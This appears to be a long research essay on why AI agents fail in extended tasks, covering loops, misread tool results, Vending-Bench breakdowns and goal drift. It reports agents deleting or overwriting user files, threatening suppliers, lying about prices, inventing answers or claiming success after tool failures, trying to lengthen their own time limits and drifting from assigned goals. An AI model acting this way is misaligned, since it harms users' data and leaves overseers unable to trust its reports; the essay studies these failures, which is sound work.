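Other agents make one edit after another. *IDE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents working in a code editor, lists "syntax error loops" and "thrashing" among its failure types and explains them as models repeatedly making similar mistakes while debugging. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, reports that agents sometimes lose track of an earlier decision and restore an interface style the developer had already replaced. Such lost context makes up 4.3 percent of the causes the analysis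 assigns. In Anthropic's own evaluations, Opus 4.6 sometimes kept revising code that already worked until it had introduced new bugs.

*Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, gives the best estimate of how often agents get stuck in loops at work. Its broad definition of an infinite loop covers three or more identical or similar tool calls in a row, repeated edits to one file, and long reasoning that leads nowhere. One example is an agent that keeps opening the same PHP syntax guide, although the contents are already in its context. A language model classified about 42,800 sessions, sampled at random from five weeks of developers' work, and flagged loops in 2,232 of them, or 5.21 percent. The team required at least 80 percent of a classifier's alarms to be correct, so roughly 1,800 of these should be real, not counting any loops it missed.

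Newer or larger models do not necessarily loop less often. Nanda and colleagues found loops in 2.18 percent of sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.59 percent with Claude Opus 4.5, even though Opus followed instructions more reliably. Developers may have given Opus harder jobs, which would explain some of the gap.

Agents get stuck much more often when small models attempt hard tasks. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three lightweight open models in six harnesses, giving each pair the same 100 bugs. Of 1,100 failed runs, 386 either looped without progress or exhausted their budget. This was the largest category of failure and about a fifth of all 1,800 runs, though it may include agents that were making slow progress when their budget ran out. Results also varied by harness. Qwen3-Coder-Next fixed 63 of the 100 bugs in one harness and 19 in another, and a model's most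 common type of failure sometimes changed with the harness, so a tendency to loop can't be attributed to the model alone.

### Is talk of being trapped common?

In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) read and sorted 3,864 bug reports from the public issue trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all closed by 12 December 2025. In 216 of them, a command hung or ran past its expected time. This category doesn't separate commands that were still running from those that had finished without the tool detecting it, which users can't easily tell apart. Another 28 reports concerned endless updates or restarts. In 45, the tool reported doing something it had not done. The researchers traced 29 bugs to infinite loops or runaway recursion and 38 to compaction that removed critical information.

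Zhang and colleagues' scheme has detailed headings for clipboard faults and keyboard shortcuts, but none for an agent that says it is trapped. Ordinary failures clearly dominate these reports, though by how much is uncertain because, as they note, users rarely report a model's mistakes as bugs. A person whose agent writes a cry for help is more likely to post a screenshot than to file an issue. Meta's categories have a similar gap. A session full of pleas for rescue would count as a loop if it also repeated itself, but otherwise might not be counted at all.

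Even the screenshots contain little talk of captivity. The closest example in the coverage of Gemini's loops is a line in PC Gamer about being trapped in a computer, and the wording doesn't make clear whether Gemini wrote it or a Reddit user was joking.

### Triggers and outcomes

| Case | What went wrong first | What the agent did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Haldane's screenshot | Failed attempts at a programming problem | Blamed the code and itself, announced a deletion | Destructive, to files it had made |
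| Gemini in Cursor | Repeated failed fixes | Self-reproach, then 86 repetitions | Harmless, apart from the unfixed bug |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Unknown | Repeated one tag to the output limit | Costly |
| Gemini CLI | A failed command that it read as a success | Moved files onto one another, then apologised | Destructive, to the user's files |
| The AI Scientist, relaunch | Its own code launched the system again | Nothing further; the processes multiplied | Costly, until a person stepped in |
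| The AI Scientist, time limit | An experiment that was too slow | Tried to lengthen the limit | Harmless, as far as the record goes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in training | A wrong reward label | Went back and forth between two answers | Harmless |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on matplotlib | Not established | Reread files for 250 steps, five times | Costly in computing time |

The outcome depended more on what the agent had permission to do than on what it wrote. Opus 4.6 wrote the wildest text in the table but could do no damage, because it was answering a maths question. Gemini CLI wrote nothing odd until the files were gone. The loops wasted money or time, and both destructive cases involved commands that change or delete files. No single trigger explains all the cases in the table. Repeated failure came before both cases of self-reproach, but in a great many other sessions an agent fails repeatedly and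 just tries something else.

### The transcripts that people share

We can't tell from eight cases how often any of this happens, partly because of how the cases became known. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers share such stories as jokes or warnings and seldom document them properly. Their own collection of 26 is more careful, and 16 of the stories are new accounts from the scientists involved, but they chose the stories for being surprising. Gemini's 86 repetitions reached several news sites within days, while the matplotlib runs, which used up 1,250 steps, appear in a technical paper.

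People are also less likely to share failures in which the agent does nothing strange. On 19 of Mehta's 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a plausible repair in all five runs, and all five failed the project's tests. Mehta also gave agents bug reports for faults that he had already fixed. Every model edited the code anyway in at least 60 percent of runs, though it was already correct. An agent that fails this way stops on time and reports success, so its user may not find out until weeks later.

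Ordinary sessions mostly go well. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with coding agents, a language model rated each session's success, and 87.5 percent scored 50 or higher. The researchers read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions and found that the most common problems were users interrupting before the agent had produced anything and agents doing work unrelated to the request.

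## How does one misread result turn into a breakdown?

Most shared transcripts begin after something has gone wrong, and nobody can rerun the session. Simulations are easier to learn from because researchers know the true state of the world and can repeat a run. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the AI-testing company Andon Labs, put nine models in charge of the same simulated vending machine. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually after the same small mistake about a delivery.

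### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders goods from them by email, and has to keep the machine stocked and set sensible prices. GPT-4o, another language model, writes the wholesalers' replies using information about the real companies. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model got five runs, most of which took five to ten hours and used about 25 million tokens.

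The agent can't touch the machine, so it restocks it by sending written instructions to a sub-agent, a second AI agent that stands in for a human worker. The sub-agent then sends back a report. Each tool use moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what has sold and whether it has new email.

The task is not difficult. One person who had never seen it worked on it for five hours and ended with a net worth (cash plus unsold stock) of $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, averaged $2,218 but sold nothing in its worst run. The model, instructions and tools were the same in every run, so the difference must come from what happened during each run.

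### An expected delivery

When the agent places an order, it receives an email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes that the goods are in storage, but the simulation may not deliver them until later in the day. If they haven't arrived when the agent tells the sub-agent to restock the machine, the sub-agent reports an error. The agent could solve this by waiting for the delivery email or checking the storage again in the afternoon, but it assumes that something has broken and tries to find out what.

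The email estimated when the goods would arrive, but the agent took it to mean they had been delivered. When the sub-agent correctly reported that the goods weren't in storage, the error looked to the agent like a malfunction.

Backlund and Petersson call this the usual way for a run to fail, in strong and weak models alike. They base this on reading transcripts, give no count, and didn't test it directly, for example by running the same models with every delivery arriving before the agent's morning. Some of the weaker models failed differently and never managed to order anything. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, removing the daily fee, a likely source of pressure, didn't increase sales, and the agent tended to skip one day after another. They also did not find that a full memory explained the failures.

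### From a missing delivery to the FBI

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. When the sub-agent couldn't stock the machine, Claude searched for emergency contacts and wrote to an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure. It also looked for a support team, but the simulation had none. Claude was in a hurry partly because it mistakenly thought the run would end after ten days without a sale. The run would actually end after ten days without paying the fee.

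Claude then sent a notice that the business was closing, but the simulation kept charging $2 a day. Claude had expected the charges to stop, so it reported them as unauthorised, first to "All Departments" and then, in another simulated email, to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. By now it was describing an automated theft through a compromised vending machine. When the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that its assets belonged to the FBI. Later replies were written as a crime database entry and a notice from the laws of physics, and the last reply was empty.

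In its crime report, Claude said $24 had been stolen and $476 was still "under attack." The $476 would have paid the fee for another 238 days.

Claude had reached this point through a series of false beliefs that made ordinary events look strange. It thought the goods had arrived, so the failed restocking looked like a system failure. A fee it had known about from the start looked like theft because it thought it had closed the business. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where long tasks go wrong, describes the general pattern, in which a single undetected mismatch between an agent's beliefs and reality can lead to a cascade of invalid actions. In a longer task, such a mismatch has more chances to arise and more steps depend on it.

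### The same mistake, other endings

In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini also assumed that goods in transit had arrived, and tried to find someone who could fix the problem. Later it stopped calling tools properly. It repeatedly wrote that it was using the `wait_for_next_day` tool to advance to the next day, but it wrote this as ordinary text, which the harness can't execute. It made no working tool calls in the roughly 1,300 messages that remained. The published excerpt contains no distress or talk of an enemy.

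Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded early on that its business had failed. About 700 messages later, it was pleading for something to do and asked whether it was "forever trapped in this digital prison". It then began narrating its actions in the third person, as a listless agent barely willing to check its inbox. While writing this way, it reopened an email about the delivery and saw from the date that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine. It asked the sub-agent to restock, and the machine made some sales.

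Gemini recovered by comparing one time with another, a check it could have made some 800 messages earlier. This meets the definition of self-recovery in *When to Intervene?* (2026), which is resolving an error through one's own later reasoning and actions, whether or not the whole task succeeds. Backlund and Petersson write that models rarely recover once they have gone off on a tangent.

The agents also drew different conclusions about what had gone wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed him every day threatening legal action, at first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's, and demanded $30,926.50. In another run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blamed poor sales on the machine's location and started looking into permits for a new one. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down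 to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

### Do current models still do this?

These were the models of early 2025. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a longer and harsher successor to the benchmark. The agent runs its business for a simulated year, in 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Deliveries can actually be late, suppliers can cheat or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. Its instructions explain that goods appear in storage automatically when they arrive and that the company will provide no help, so the agent has less reason to search for a support team.

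The best current models get through the year without breaking down. GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in September 2026 with an average of $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no decline. Astra's published margin of error of $1,074 supports this, because a single run that ended with nothing would have pushed it above $3,000.

The rest of the leaderboard is harder to interpret because it ranks average balances and doesn't count breakdowns. Grok 4.3 ended with an average of $35, but its $465 loss could have come from bad bargaining as well as from breakdowns. Even the leaders could do much better. Epoch AI's summary page, *Vending-Bench 2*, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

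Models also still have false beliefs. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), they misremember prices all the time. The company therefore calls a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By this test, all three models lied to suppliers, which is the main problem the post describes. An agent that misremembers a price now usually pays too much and carries on.

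The most similar recent case to the 2025 breakdowns is an agent that suspected its suppliers weren't real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short Chinese media report on a post by Andon Labs, puts Claude Fable 5.2 in twelfth place with $9,628, behind Gemini 4 Carbon in first with $16,484. Fable worked out that it was in a test and remembered the original paper. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a set-up, and it was partly right, since the benchmark does include failing suppliers. Fable kept trading, but it placed small orders and missed the wholesale discounts. The report quotes Andon Labs as saying that caution explains only part of the poor result.

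A simulation can't show how often such breakdowns happen in real businesses. Andon Labs and Anthropic also had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real customers. In the first phase, in 2025, it lost money and for a while claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. So at least one odd false belief arose outside a simulation, though its cause may have been quite different from a misread delivery date.

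### From a failed action to a broken environment

Why would an agent conclude from a few failures that its environment is broken? Suppose it starts by giving this a probability of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. By Bayes' rule, each failure multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities in a broken and a working environment. Say the agent assumes that its actions fail 90 percent of the time in a broken environment and 30 percent of the time in a working one. The ratio is 3, and after three failures the odds are

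(1/19) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/19 ≈ 1.42

This is a probability of 59 percent, so the agent now thinks its environment is probably broken.

The multiplication is correct, but the 30 percent is wrong because the agent overestimates its own reliability. As with the misclicked "Publish" button, an agent that restocks before the delivery will fail just as often when everything works as when something is broken. The true ratio is therefore 1, and repeated failures give the agent no reason to blame the environment.

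| | Agent that counts each failure as three times likelier if the environment is broken | Agent that counts it as equally likely either way |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 5% |
| After one failure | 14% | 5% |
| After two failures | 32% | 5% |
| After three failures | 59% | 5% |
| After a network test then succeeds | 1.5% | 0.06% |

The last row assumes that the agent suspects the network is blocked and tests this by fetching a web page. Suppose the fetch succeeds with probability 0.01 if the network is blocked and 0.95 if it isn't. A success multiplies the odds of a block by 0.01/0.95, or about 1/95, which more than cancels the three failures. A failed fetch would have multiplied the odds by 0.99/0.05, or about 20, and even the agent in the right-hand column should then have raised its estimate from 5 percent to 51 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the benefit of such a test when it interpreted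 a successful search as evidence of a cleverer filter.

Repeating the same click adds no new evidence, so even if the ratio of 3 were right for the first failure, the agent's suspicion should stay at 14 percent. Notes can make the problem worse, because an agent that records its suspicion at 59 percent and starts the next session from that figure will reach 97 percent after three more failures counted the same way.

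The numbers are only an illustration, and a language model doesn't necessarily calculate anything like this. But the scheme applies exactly to Claude's $2 fee. In a normal run the fee is certain to arrive every day, so the ratio can't be higher than 1, and the charge could never have been evidence of a crime.

### Do agents blame the environment more than themselves?

There is some direct evidence that models point out their own mistakes less often than mistakes from other sources. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested this with school-level maths problems by placing an identical wrong statement in different parts of a model's input. The model rarely pointed out the error when the statement appeared as its own earlier thought, but often did when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory. An agent with this habit would question a sub-agent's error report before it questioned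 its own belief about a delivery.

However, the researchers counted only cases in which the model explicitly named and rejected the wrong statement, and models often reached the right answer without commenting on the error. The result suggests that an agent should also be fairly good at spotting mistakes in its own notes, since it receives them as a memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistaken notes still lasted for months, perhaps because they no longer included the details needed to check them.

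*ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents in a large collection of connected tools, comes closer to this behaviour. When a tool failed temporarily, models often treated the failure as permanent and gave up instead of trying again or using another tool. Even a model with superior reasoning skills often used its fluency to explain the failure away. Models also tended to assume, without checking, that the environment started out empty, and so bought products the user already had.

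An overestimate of their own reliability would explain the models' behavior in the Vending-Bench runs just as well as a self-serving bias, the human tendency to take credit for success and blame others for failure. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied a two-player game in which each player judged how much of a good or bad outcome was their own doing. The language-model agents showed a smaller bias than people did and chose the middle of the scale 74 percent of the time. The game was very different from a long run with failing tools, but the result gives no reason to think that models generally protect their reputation.

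### Experiments with broken tools

Most misread results don't lead to a breakdown. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool fail at a chosen point. In 2,100 runs with such a fault, the agents reached the right result in 45.6 percent, stated a wrong answer as fact in 17.3 percent, and reported the problem or gave no result in the rest.

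The kind of fault made more difference than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error message, 38.3 percent of runs ended in a made-up answer. In one, the agent added up the half of the rows it received and gave a company's total revenue as $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. When the system refused permission, only 15.3 percent of runs ended in a made-up answer, and most agents reported that they couldn't get the data. A further experiment kept the tool and the moment of failure fixed and varied only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2 percent of runs with partial data and 16 percent of runs with an explicit refusal, so much of the gap must come from the content of the result.

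Kaynar and colleagues found that agents were less likely to invent an answer after many failed attempts. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times made up an answer in 7 percent of runs and failed honestly in 82 percent, while those that repeated it at most once made one up in 20.7 percent. Repetition may not be what makes agents honest, because they retry mostly when the tool has openly refused them, and a refusal is hard to mistake for data. The runs also stopped after 20 steps, whereas Claude's first message about the FBI was number 359, so the experiment can't show how an agent behaves after hundreds of steps.

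Reasoning before acting helped the agents notice faulty data. When the researchers removed the reasoning step, false answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. An instruction never to invent a value reduced false answers to 13.7 percent overall but had no effect on partial data, because an agent can't apply the instruction to a gap it hasn't detected.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model does right after a tool fails. The researchers asked for a single value, such as an account balance, that only a tool could supply, and made sure it never did. Their main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of the Village's Gemini. When the tool reported an error, the model was honest every time under a typical set of instructions. When the tool reported success but returned a blacked-out value, the model misled the user in 45.3 percent of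 cases, either by giving a value anyway or by inventing a reason for having none.

The model could often recognise the failure when required to. Adding an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate of misleading answers from 14.1 percent to 0.87 percent. Many of these misreadings therefore happened because the model did not check whether the tool had worked.

An explicit error message doesn't always prevent a false answer. Kaynar and colleagues still saw false answers after refusals, and *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) reports that models sometimes claim success after a visible failure. Perhaps the difference is that an agent with a longer task can piece together an answer from other files and figures, while Sethi's model had only a single lookup.

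In these tests, the model invented a value much more often than it invented an obstacle. Sethi and colleagues found that it blamed a nonexistent rule or limit on its abilities in at most 1.74 percent of answers under their own instructions. So a failed tool rarely leads to an invented restriction in short tests, at least with this model.

All these agents noticed too little, though the Vending-Bench agents did notice that something was wrong. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes a test of how agents respond when their last action changed nothing on the screen. An agent gets full marks for recognising the failure and adapting, half for adapting without mentioning it, and none for carrying on as if the action had worked. Claude would probably have scored well at first, because it saw immediately that the restocking had failed. But it got the reason wrong, which this kind of test barely measures.

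Agents often misuse tool results in ordinary failures too. *Aegis* (2025) sorted the failed tasks of agents using GPT-4.1, a model from the same period as those tested in Vending-Bench. The agents had misused information from earlier tool results in 25 percent of the failed airline tasks, 33 percent of the failed customer-relations software tasks and 67 percent of the failed retail tasks. The researchers attribute this to distraction by other material in the context, since the model could usually carry out the same operations in isolation.

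### When the environment really is broken

An agent that always blamed itself would also do badly. GPT-5.1 struggled in Vending-Bench 2 mainly because it trusted its environment and suppliers too much, according to Andon Labs, quoted in Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It once paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. In that simulation, a 5 percent starting probability that the other side is at fault is probably too low.

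Whoever judges an agent can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true report. In 336 of the 1,024 items in Sethi and colleagues' test, the user had asked for something the tool couldn't provide. When an agent said so, the model grading the answers sometimes marked this as an invented excuse. A person checked ten such verdicts and agreed with none. The grader needed to know what the tool could do, and so does anyone reading a transcript in which an agent complains of being blocked.

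A correct diagnosis can also greatly improve an agent's results. In part of their experiment, Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on a file the agents couldn't open. DeepSeek-V4, the strongest model they tested, went from 9.7 percent correct results on these tasks to 81.9 percent. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, reached only 4.2 percent. The same freedom would be dangerous in an agent that had misdiagnosed the problem, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro when it aimed to take down a firewall to defeat an imaginary enemy.

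Retrying is sometimes the right way to test whether a fault is temporary. In Kaynar's experiment, three of the nine kinds of fault were temporary, including a locked database, and each retry of those had a 50% chance of success. A temporary fault would survive three retries only one time in eight, so three failures are fairly good evidence that waiting won't help. But they don't show whether the cause is a broken machine or the agent's own mistake, because repeating the mistake also fails every time.

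To settle that, the agent has to check something outside its own reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude from the research on self-correction that models don't reliably improve their answers by rethinking them without new outside information. In Vending-Bench, the agent could have got that information by rechecking its storage inventory in the afternoon.

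## Does a long context cause the drift?

Before Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to the FBI about its vending machine, it had already sent several other emergency emails, and each became part of what it read before writing the next. People often explain such drift, meaning a gradual departure from the task or from a true picture of the environment, by saying that the context got too long. That can mean three different things:

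- A model gets worse at finding and using what it needs as the text it receives gets longer.
- A model copies its own earlier mistakes, even when the text is fairly short.
- A harness that shortens the history to a summary or a set of notes drops an important fact or keeps a false one.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If length causes the drift, a long history without mistakes should do as much harm as an equally long one full of mistakes. If the model is copying its own earlier output, the mistakes should matter more than the length. If summaries cause the drift, it should appear only after the harness has cut something from the context.

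### The day the memory filled up

In Vending-Bench, the harness showed the model only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. Once the history reached that size, the input stopped growing and the oldest messages began to drop out. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day this happened with the average day each model stopped making sales.

| Model | Memory full (day) | Sales stop (day) | Difference (days) |
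|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

The correlation between the two dates is 0.167, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input can't be the whole explanation for the failures. But the correlation is low only because of one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. For the other eight, it is about 0.81.

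Neither correlation settles the question, because both are very imprecise with so few points. The usual 95 percent interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75 for all nine models, and from 0.25 to 0.96 for the eight. Each point is also an average, and results varied widely between runs. The paper reports identical average and worst results for Gemini 2.0 Pro, so its point may come from a single run.

Even a high correlation wouldn't show that a full memory causes failure, because the number of tokens a model uses per simulated day affects both when its memory fills and when it fails. A model that writes a lot each day fills its memory sooner, and it also tends to use up its 2,000 messages in fewer days, which leaves it less time to sell anything. Gemini 2.0 Pro's failure may even have made its memory fill later, because an agent that gives up on day 25 and then mostly skips to the next morning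 writes very little.

Four models kept selling for two weeks or more after their memory was full, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lasted another 51 days. Its input had stopped growing by then, so growth in length can't explain why it eventually stopped selling. Haiku stopped more than three weeks before its memory filled. The table doesn't rule out forgetting, however, since seven of the nine models stopped selling after the harness had begun discarding their oldest messages. The models had tools for taking notes, but these didn't necessarily help, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never read any of them.

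Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with three memory sizes. It did best with 10,000 tokens, worse with 30,000 and worst with 60,000. This is some evidence that more text does harm, though it comes from five runs per setting of one weak model. The largest setting was well below the 100,000 tokens or more that the tested models could accept, so a breakdown doesn't require a context near the model's limit.

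### What length does to recall

Length alone has some effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which performance fell even when the added text was only whitespace. Serval also tested which abilities suffer by having Qwen3-8B, a small open model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, process 400 records one at a time. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers, or flag the record as a duplicate if the code had appeared before.

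The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps across 20 runs, but it got worse at spotting duplicates. Its error rate rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second. It got no worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. It often missed codes from 150 steps back, but by design these could appear only later in a run, so part of the rise reflects harder questions. The model also formed small false beliefs about its own past. It mistook a new code for one it had already seen once in the first half of the runs, and did so 39 times in the second.

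Irrelevant text also easily disrupted the counter. When Serval put a block of it before every message, the model lost count in all 20 runs. At step 100, the blocks added only about 800 tokens to a prompt that was already nearly 6,000 tokens long, so the total length is very unlikely to have been the reason.

Serval then raised the count in one of the model's past answers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to the correct number within one or two steps. It was continuing from its last answer rather than recounting the records.

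### Copying one's own mistakes

A language model chooses each action by sampling from a probability distribution that depends on everything in its context:

P(*a*ₜ | instructions, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

Here *a* is an action and *o* is the tool result that followed it. The model's next action therefore depends partly on its own past actions. Models are trained to continue a text in a likely way, and after a page of mistakes, another mistake is fairly likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calls this self-conditioning.

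Long tasks would be hard even without self-conditioning, in which a model's accuracy per step falls as its mistakes accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect run falls to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent, after 693.

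Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common words to numbers. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in the initial test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

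The researchers then edited the history, replacing the model's past answers with ones that had a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each addition separately, so a wrong total carried over from the previous turn didn't count as a new mistake. Even with a perfect history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell further when a history with the same number of turns contained more errors.

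Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but still got worse when it contained errors. Reasoning before answering helped more than size did. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues note that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers while thinking, perhaps because of how they were trained, or because the harness removed their previous reasoning.

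A simple calculation shows how much copying past mistakes could raise a model's error rate. Suppose a model errs with probability *e* when its history is clean, and with probability *e* + *cf* when a fraction *f* of its past steps were mistakes, where *c* is the strength of copying. Over a long run, the fraction settles where *f* = *e* + *cf*, which gives *f* = *e*/(1 − *c*). If *e* is 2 percent, the model ends up erring 4 percent of the time when *c* is 0.5 and 20 percent of the time when *c* is 0.9. In this calculation, copying multiplies mistakes that first arise from something else, such as a misread delivery date.

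To estimate how often this happens to real agents, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar had occurred in roughly 20 percent of failures in one benchmark, 33 percent in another and 48 percent in the third. These estimates are rough, and the categories they counted include blaming the wrong cause and misjudging progress, which an agent can do without copying anything.

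Unlike a model adding up numbers, an agent also has tools that usually return an error when something has gone wrong. With small models, this may not be enough. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that when small models repeat a failed action, the cause is the wording of that action, which is still in the context, and not the error message. Deleting both the action and the error message would remove the wording that prompts the repetition, but also the information about what went wrong.

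*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes another problem with removing errors from an agent's context. If an agent has sent a wrong order to a supplier, deleting the record of it doesn't cancel the order, and the agent loses its best evidence of why the wrong goods will arrive.

Agents can also copy good examples. *When to Intervene?* looked at runs in which an agent had recovered from one error and later made another. The agent recovered from the later error 76 percent of the time when it was the same type as the first, and 47.5 percent of the time when it was a different type. Some types of error may be easier to fix, so experience may not explain the whole gap.

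*Experience Rot* (2026) tested more directly whether agents copy a whole way of working. Six models attempted a task after an earlier one whose procedure was now out of date. When the researchers wrote a history in which the agent read back what it had stored, 84 percent of runs made the same check after their first change, and 88 percent succeeded. When the written history ended with just an announcement that the event was scheduled, 17 percent checked and 58 percent succeeded. When the agents had done the earlier task themselves, 30 percent checked and 46 percent succeeded. A habit of not checking can therefore carry over from one task to the next even if the history contains no visible mistake. In Vending-Bench, an agent that had never needed to recheck its storage would have had no example of doing so.

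### Drifting away from a goal

An agent can also gradually abandon what it was told to do. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this in a simulated investment firm. The agent managed a portfolio with one assigned goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter of trading. The agent received news articles and stakeholder emails that favoured the opposite goal, but none contained an order to change course.

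The main drift score is the share of the available budget that an agent put into stocks matching its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share in the test run. If those shares are 80 and 60 percent, the score is 0.2. A second score measures inaction, where the agent keeps stocks it should have sold. Each condition had 20 runs.

Under pressure for 30 quarters, agents with a plainly stated profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with an emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents that their assigned goal was their one and only goal greatly reduced the drift. In a harder version, agents had to pursue the opposite goal for up to 64 quarters and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after more than 90,000 tokens, and its only lapse was a slight failure to sell old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters.

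Arike and colleagues tried three changes to the history to find out why:

- They replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length, consisting of a single repeated token. Drift was much lower and hardly grew with length, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell.
- They kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies and tool use with random strings. The more of these the history contained, the more the agent drifted.
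- They swapped histories between the best and the worst model. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude bought some of the wrong stocks for the first time when it took over from GPT-4o mini.

The pattern suggests that agents mostly copy what they appear to have been doing, and that distance from the instructions matters less, but the evidence is limited. A repeated token is about the easiest text to ignore, so that test is a poor guide to the effect of 90,000 tokens of real trading. An agent that has seen itself reply in gibberish may do so again. It will then get a high drift score because it makes no trades, even though it hasn't adopted another goal. Most of the correlations behind the second test and most of the differences in the third were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the case for copying only suggestive.

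Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted noticeably in 30 quarters of pressure. But when the newer models took over a portfolio and a history from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, many continued in the same direction. Reasoning helped, though less completely than in Sinha's task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal in thinking mode but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the right goal.

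In another test, the researchers rewrote the goal in the models' instructions and had the models continue from their own history. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal when thinking mode was on, but kept following the old one when it was off. In this simulation, a long run of pressure was no longer enough to make models of late 2025 drift, but a bad history often was. Neither experiment covers the strongest models of late 2026, which are a generation newer.

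### Stuck on the first idea

In another version of the copying explanation, agents settle on an early assumption or habit and don't revise it. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "in-context locking". In its benchmark, agents have to discover hidden rules, such as how each letter on a grid affects their score and energy as they move around it. The heaviest runs involve more than 400 tool calls. People outscored all five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that struggled in the AI Village. Gemini scored highest among the models in two of the three environments, so its troubles in the Village don't show that it was generally worse at long tasks than other models of its time.

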